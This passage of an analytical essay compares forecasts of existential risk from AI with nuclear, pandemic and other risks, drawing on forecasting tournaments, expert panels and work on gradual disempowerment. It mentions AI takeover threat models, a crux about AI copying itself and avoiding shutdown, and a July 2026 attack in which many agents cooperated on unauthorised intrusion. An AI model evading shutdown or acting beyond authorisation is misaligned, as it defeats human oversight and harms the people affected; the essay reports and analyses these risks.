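| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
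| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. On these figures, an AI catastrophe is about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the results on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

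AI ranks first only over longer periods. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, ten times their figure for AI. But they thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2050.

Toby Ord also ranks AI above nuclear war and nuclear war above natural hazards, although his figures are much higher. He and the superforecasters disagree about engineered pandemics. Ord thinks they are over 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought they were only about a seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so participants never debated these figures as they had debated AI.

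Dividing the superforecasters' median for AI by their median for all causes gives AI 24% of the risk of a global catastrophe and 38% of the risk of extinction. The 38% is uncertain because their medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to only 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. AI makes up 81% of the 0.47%. The superforecasters may have included other dangers in the total, or rounded it up to 1%.

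Specialists gave higher figures than the superforecasters. The 29 AI experts who answered put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the 0.38% that the 88 superforecasters gave. Specialists from all fields together put extinction from any cause at 6% and a global catastrophe at 20%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 3% and 6% come from different groups, so dividing one by the other doesn't show what share of the risk experts assign to AI. The AI experts may have put the total well above 6%.

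The organisers also asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on any of them. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share when they answered the $50 billion question again after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but had been more neglected. A forecaster can therefore put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and still think AI risk is the best use of another researcher's time.

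### Why the two groups disagreed

The groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. Alexander points out that they gave similar answers on risks with plenty of past data, such as climate change and natural epidemics. This makes it unlikely that either group was simply bad at forecasting, but it does not show which was right about AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 near-term questions and found that the two groups did about equally well overall, which does not show which was right about AI either.

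Commenters on the announcement noted that 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been more worried than those who left. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

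McCluskey also explained why the debate changed so few minds. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers encouraged people to spread their attention widely, so there was little time to discuss when AI would become dangerous. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and in 2022 he had little evidence to show them that it wasn't. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, but when the organisers went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

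Estimates did change on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Alexander reports that between summer 2022 and summer 2023, its users' estimate of the probability of a global catastrophe from AI rose from 6% to 15%, while their estimate for any cause rose from 30% to 38%. Dividing the AI estimate by the estimate for any cause gives AI's share, which roughly doubled from 20% to 39%. Alexander notes that the site is popular with people who worry about existential risk, so the change in the estimates is more informative than their level.

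Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no event would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This is a reason to be wary of the highest figures, but no event would soon prove a very low figure for 2100 wrong either.

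The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

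Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general. This outlook affects their estimates of total risk more than the share they assign to AI. If one person's estimates are all double another's, their totals differ but their AI shares are almost the same.

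Very small estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when answering in odds, such as one in a million, than in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could change the ranking of causes with estimates below 0.1%.

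### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The tournament did not settle whether the two sides would agree if they had more time to discuss AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

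The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Many of them came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

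The project also defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does. It counted only extinction and collapses that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of prosperous people would not count.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
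| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first answer) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question after two months | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outthinks humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

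The groups moved slightly closer together, but not mainly because they persuaded each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Their median rose, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Opponents met on moderated video calls every two weeks. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer.

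The groups also agreed that AI would probably outthink people in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The median sceptic expected people to remain the main force shaping the future for another 350 years. Some sceptics argued that an AI system would need physical abilities to do severe damage, and that some tasks would still require humans. A person's estimate of when AGI will arrive may therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous they think it will be.

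The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone is hard, and that many things would have to go wrong at once. The concerned participants started from the observation that large mammals often died out when humans arrived on new continents, and they thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Eli Lifland had the same disagreement with Carlsmith about which question to ask. The sceptics also gave much less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

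The concerned participants' median forecast was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, and 32 times the sceptics' for the deaths of more than 60% of people. But the gap between the medians grew from about 20 percentage points on the first question to 31 on the second. The sceptics thought mass death more likely than extinction, but the groups disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive on remote islands.

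The 30% and 40% in the last row are close, but they answer a broader question than the other rows do. It covers a thousand years instead of 77 and includes outcomes that are not existential, such as a halving of the population or average well-being below 4 out of 10. We can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap. The sceptics did spread the risk fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned participants placed most of it before 2100.

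The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if the group found this, and the concerned participants would be reassured if it didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5.

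One reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning the answer. Someone who gives 0.1% should see at most a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic may still change their mind completely, but expecting to do so would be inconsistent with their current estimate.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated on something that nobody had authorised, which gave sceptics some of the real-world evidence they had asked for. The attack did not satisfy this crux, which requires a system that can keep going when people try to stop it.

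### Wave 9 of the expert panel

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel that had supplied its AGI dates to compare AI with other dangers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, far more than the tournament's group of AI specialists. The ninth round of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

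Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe in two scenarios. In one, progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress is rapid, and AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
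|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress case, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The organisers calculated the share of the risk that each person assigned to AI before taking the median, which avoids the problem with the 2008 conference survey. The median share was 67% after rapid progress and roughly 30% after slow progress.

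If AI's 2% in the slow world is about 30% of the total, the total there is about 7%, which leaves about 5% for other causes. In the rapid world, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10 percentage points of it, which also leaves 5%. The experts seem to have thought that faster AI progress would make AI much more dangerous without greatly changing the risk from other causes. This is only a rough check because it combines medians.

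The shares also depend on how people assign causes. If an AI system's false alarm started a nuclear war, one forecaster might attribute the war to AI and another might attribute it to nuclear weapons. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

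These figures are not probabilities of extinction, and they exclude a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. In the tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from AI were between a sixth and a quarter of those for a global catastrophe from AI. If the same ratio held here, the 10% would imply an extinction risk of about 2%, but the ratio comes from different forecasters, who did not assume rapid progress.

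The experts thought much smaller disasters were far more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They gave a global catastrophe by then a 5% chance, even if AI progressed rapidly. They most often expected the smaller events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Some forecasters thought early disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

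### When rapid progress supplies most of the risk

The expected risk depends on how likely rapid progress is. Suppose that the slow and rapid worlds are the only possibilities, and let *p* be the chance of rapid progress by 2030. The rapid world then contributes *p* × 10% to the risk by 2100, and the slow world contributes (1 − *p*) × 2%. The rapid world contributes more when:

10*p* > 2(1 − *p*), so 12*p* > 2, and *p* > 1/6

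| Chance of rapid progress | From the rapid world | From the slow world | Total risk by 2100 | Share from the rapid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 16.7% (one in six) | 1.67% | 1.67% | 3.3% | 50% |
| 30% | 3% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 68% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 6% | 83% |

Someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at only one in five should therefore still expect most of the risk to come from it. Preventing rapid progress would remove less than half of the total risk in that case, because a slow world still has a 2% risk. Rapid progress raises the risk by eight percentage points, to 10%, so preventing it would cut the total by half or more only if its chance of happening were at least one in four.

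The largest simplification leaves out everything between slow and rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* reported from an earlier round that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for a middle path. The organisers later corrected this account of the question after readers disputed it, so the figures serve here only as an example. If the middle path had a 5% risk, the total would be 5.3% and the rapid world would supply 43% of it. If the middle path had a 3% risk, the rapid world would supply 53%. With a middle path included, a chance of rapid progress above one in six is therefore no longer enough for the rapid world to supply most of the risk. The result also depends on the middle path's risk, which the published medians do not include.

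The calculation also applies the same pair of risks to everyone, but people who expect rapid progress may also think it more dangerous than others do. It would be better to multiply each person's own figures and then combine the results, as the organisers did for the AI shares.

The two worlds differ in how fast AI progresses up to 2030, not in how powerful it eventually becomes. In the slow world, AI could be only an assistant in 2030 and still outperform people at nearly everything by 2060. Many of the experts probably had such a future in mind, since the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert in the previous round expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. Their answers are consistent with this, as all but 0.08 percentage points of the slow world's 2% risk comes after 2030.

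The one in six threshold therefore understates how much of the risk comes from powerful future systems. If progress is either rapid or slow, with a one in six chance of rapid progress, the rapid world contributes 50% of the total risk. If powerful future systems account for all of the risk in the rapid world and half of it in the slow one, they contribute 75% of the total.

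## Counting harm from less powerful systems

Several researchers argue that less powerful AI systems could also lead to an existential catastrophe, without ever outsmarting humanity, and that the usual estimates don't count the ways this could happen.

How much an estimate leaves out depends on the question asked. Carlsmith counted only power-seeking AI, while the forecasting tournament and the expert panel counted only deaths. The AI Impacts question about "future AI advances" covers every route, although respondents may have thought mostly of the familiar ones.

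### Three routes without a takeover

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) bases its argument only on AI systems that already existed or that developers were clearly close to releasing. It argues that these systems could add to existential risk indirectly, by making other catastrophes more likely or making people worse at responding to them. For example, algorithms that spread falsehoods about vaccines make a pandemic harder to contain, and an AI arms race raises tension between nuclear powers.

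A plausible pathway can still carry very little risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also list carbon emissions from training AI, and cite an estimate that the whole technology industry produced 3% to 3.6% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. Even if AI had caused all of the industry's emissions, and climate risk rose in proportion to emissions, AI would account for less than 0.004 percentage points of Ord's 0.1% estimate for climate change.

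The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, focuses more on how such harms combine. She calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *Accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken societies over time, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Each disruption spreads through the links between economies, governments and armies, and feedback can make it larger. For instance, citizens might resist government surveillance, and the government might respond with more surveillance.

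Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. Deepfakes have made it hard for people to know what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with crises at home fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

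No system in this story is superintelligent, but some are much more capable than those of 2026. They maintain and improve themselves, which is one reason the new jobs people expected never appear.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a healthy society can survive a shock of size 100. AI-related harms lower this limit by three points a year, and repairs and reforms raise it by two. After 40 years the limit is 60, so a blackout of size 70 that the society would once have survived now causes a collapse. If repairs and reforms restored three points a year, the same harms could continue indefinitely without weakening the society. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on damage outpacing repair for a long time, which a long list of harms does not show.

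*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to pay for labour, which gives people money and therefore a say in what the economy produces.

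If AI systems did nearly all the work, companies and governments could prosper without most people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can be less attentive to their citizens than states funded by taxes. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, so the effect is not inevitable, but Norway still needs people to run its economy and its police.

People might see this coming and still find it hard to stop. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to faster competitors, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Some remedies would create new weaknesses. If the government shared out the wealth AI produced, citizens would have an income but depend on a government that no longer needed them. Owning shares might not protect them either. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still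 lost power to entrepreneurs.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence over the future. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an "additional" 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. That is far higher than the median answers in the AI Impacts surveys.

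This argument requires AI that can replace people in almost all their roles, including as workers, officials and companions. Systems that capable would be powerful future systems, or close to it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt that a catastrophe requires a takeover, but their argument is consistent with most of the risk coming from systems far more capable than today's.

### Whether people could recover

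Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from every past collapse of civilisation, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. Covid-19, for instance, began in one region and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

Her reply explains why a collapse might spread to every country, leaving no unaffected region to help the others, but not why the collapse would last. Covid-19 disrupted the whole world, and most economies recovered within a few years. If accumulated harms had a 20% chance of causing a global collapse this century, and one in fifty collapses were permanent, they would add 0.4% to existential risk. To match Ord's 10% for unaligned AI, half of the collapses would have to be permanent.

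Kulveit and colleagues have a better explanation of why the damage might last. Even the worst governments have depended on people, who could strike, refuse to pay taxes or revolt, and on soldiers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that relied on machines for its revenue and security would be much harder to remove. But this argument holds only once AI can replace nearly everyone, so the best reason to expect permanent harm applies only to the most capable systems.

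Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way of ever regaining it. By this definition, people who have little say in government but could still bring the economy to a halt have not permanently lost their influence.

The disempowerment that researchers can observe today is much more limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's use of language models for cases in which a model distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not authentically their own. These problems could become structural if teams of people and AI systems outcompeted people working alone despite having them. For now, a user can usually close the program and ask someone else.

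Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat people as onlookers. He argues that their scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different approaches, which would make a worldwide loss of control less likely.

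The criticism is too strong when applied to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and for corrective feedback that eventually fails. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, but they expect competition and automated policing to defeat it. Both sides have some historical support, since the machine-breakers won little in the short term but later labour movements won a great deal. Resistance does not necessarily make the future safer, either. Jedlička himself thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

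### Adding a risk factor without counting it twice

Ord gives nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and engineered pandemics 3.3%. If AI raised both risks by half, the increases would be very different:

- Nuclear war: 0.1% × 0.5 = 0.05 percentage points
- Engineered pandemics: 3.3% × 0.5 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

Adding these to Ord's total could count some of the risk twice. His figures cover the century to 2120, so his 3.3% may already allow for people using AI to design viruses. If so, the risk without AI would be 2.2% (3.3% ÷ 1.5), AI would account for the other 1.1 points, and the total would stay the same.

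The other way to count twice is to list the same catastrophe under two causes. If someone uses AI to design a virus that ends humanity, the catastrophe can go under AI or under pandemics, but not both. The simplest way to avoid this is to ask how much the total would fall if AI had no direct or indirect effect. The table shows this reduction for Ord's figures, again assuming that the risks are independent.

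| | Direct AI risk only | AI's effect comes on top of Ord's figures | Ord's figures already include AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk with AI | 17.8% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Total risk without AI | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| Difference AI makes, in percentage points | 9.1 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| AI share | 51% | 55% | 57% |

Counting AI as a risk factor raises AI's share of the total risk by only four to six percentage points, whichever way we read Ord's figures. The order of the causes stays the same. AI would have to triple the risk from engineered pandemics, or multiply the nuclear risk by a hundred, for either to match Ord's 10% for unaligned AI.

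The indirect effects matter more to someone who doubts that AI would take over but accepts Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered viruses. If this person puts the direct risk from AI at 1%, the indirect risk would be larger if AI raised the pandemic risk by about a third. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave low estimates for both dangers. Raising their figures for extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens by half would add only about 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.38% for AI itself. Nearly all of that increase would come from nuclear weapons.

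One of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's pathways ends in risk from AI itself. Countries or companies racing to build better systems may neglect safety, and they could still be neglecting it when someone builds AGI. If an estimate of the risk from unaligned AI already assumes such a race, adding this pathway separately would count the same danger twice.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say AI could also help people respond to these dangers, but they set those benefits aside. A full estimate has to include them. If AI raised the pandemic risk by half, but better vaccines and earlier warnings cut the raised risk by a quarter, the net increase would be 12.5% (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125), or about 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.7.

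### The evidence on biological and nuclear risk

The increase of one half is an assumption, and the evidence these researchers offer for a large increase in biological risk is indirect. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether AI could design toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. She takes it as a warning that AI, combined with specialist knowledge, can lower the technical barriers to making biological and chemical weapons. But a nerve agent does not spread from person to person, and a design still has to be made into a weapon. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to AI's success in predicting how proteins fold, and admit that the step from there to dangerous pathogens is speculative. Eric Xing's objection that making an organism is much harder than designing one applies to both examples.

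Researchers could get more direct evidence by asking people to carry out harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI. Even then, the effect on existential risk would depend on who benefited. Suppose that 80% of the risk comes from state weapons programmes, which already employ experts, and 20% from small groups. If AI raised the risk from states by a tenth and tripled the risk from small groups, the total would rise by about half:

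0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.48

If AI also tripled the risk from states, the risk from engineered pandemics in Ord's table would equal the risk from unaligned AI. A test that used only beginners could therefore miss the most important effect, which is the added risk from states.

For nuclear war, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mainly argue that an AI arms race could turn into a military conflict, and that better hacking could upset the balance between rivals. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, but it is much weaker evidence that they could get into nuclear command systems, or that a government would respond to such an attack with a nuclear strike.

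### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Experts take the misuse of less powerful systems seriously. In the Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for the five years to late 2030, and could revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks the risks by average severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These are the top five, with misalignment added for comparison.

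| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
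| Misalignment | Not in the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The top five are so close that their order means little. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them.

The ranking gives some support to people who think the AI safety debate pays too little attention to misuse and concentrated power. But it is weak evidence about existential risk, because the study set a low threshold for a catastrophe. A million deaths qualified, although so did the worldwide collapse of democracy, which could do far more lasting damage. The study cites forecasting tournament estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people by 2030.

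The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both the weapons category and the dangerous capabilities category, which also includes deception and self-copying by AI systems. The ranking therefore doesn't separate the risks of less powerful systems from those of more powerful ones.

For the same reason, we can't combine the 24 figures into one overall chance of catastrophe, and the experts did not estimate one. If the 18 risks they put above 10% under business as usual were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>). If those risks all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure.

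### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics worry mainly that talk of extinction draws public attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

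In a study by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about current harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans before collecting the data, which made it harder to report only the results that suited them.

These experiments are good evidence that people do not simply swap one worry for the other, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage or about institutions. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* take attention away from present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández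 and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

A regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between preventing ordinary harms and reducing existential risk. If Kasirzadeh is right, though, some of the work serves both purposes. Inspectors who make power grids harder to hack would prevent ordinary blackouts and also remove one of the shocks that could bring down a weakened society.

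## Checking whether the estimates can be relied on

Estimates of the risk by 2100 can't be checked yet, so the closest available test is how accurate the same people's shorter-term forecasts have been. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly underestimated progress in AI, but their accuracy was not clearly related to how dangerous they thought AI would be.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

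In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to this result and to the scores language models later achieved on three standard tests.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
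|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent evidence when they all reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

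On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups scored about the same over all 38 questions.

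The typical participant in either group also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, so people who expect little change score well in a short contest. They would forecast poorly if something unprecedented happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. We therefore can't use their track records to tell which estimates of extinction risk are better.

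The AI results suggest that the superforecasters' dates for very capable systems were too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes similar errors in an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. In the second year, machine learning researchers made better forecasts of test scores, but superforecasters still underestimated the scores.

However, expecting AI sooner doesn't necessarily make someone much more worried. The sceptics who debated AI risk in 2023 expected highly capable AI by 2100 but still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. Test scores can't show whether they were right about what such systems would do. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and experts at 9%.

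Even a much longer record might not show who is good at judging small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The second forecaster could still have an excellent record. Under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better.

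The number is so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters work on different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If they forecast the same events, that luck would cancel out, and somewhat over 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If all the events had a true probability below 1%, little more than a thousand would be enough. Researchers could run such a test on floods or industrial accidents, but it would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that skill in one field may not carry over to another. For example, few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year.

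### Past frequencies, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts, but not to companies using them or to the forecasts as research. Their reason is that governments have to justify restricting what people do. They see three ways to justify a probability, and argue that none works for existential risk from AI.

Car insurers can rely on the frequency of past accidents, since choosing a different set of similar drivers might change the estimated risk by only about 20%. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn from any of these how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extending a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably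 give a very low estimate of risk, which would apply only to current technology.

*Theory.* Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, and they can use physics to calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Theory has also settled a question about a new technology. In 1942, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, scientists asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others understood the reactions well enough to calculate that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it. No comparable theory predicts what a superintelligence would want or whether people could stop it.

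That leaves estimates based on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Among superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly ordinary speculation, for example that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. The academic literature may not be much firmer. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support.

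The ranking of the risks may be more reliable than the probabilities assigned to them. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* distinguishes *calibration*, whether events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, from *discrimination*, whether likelier events get higher numbers. Ord's table could rank the dangers correctly even if every number in it were wrong. But nobody can check the ranking against outcomes either, and the article's author would put AI much lower.

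These arguments are convincing reasons not to treat an estimate as a measurement, but less convincing reasons to do without probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can keep track of who forecasts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about forecasts of AI progress, and would like more forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and the economy. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would make it worse.

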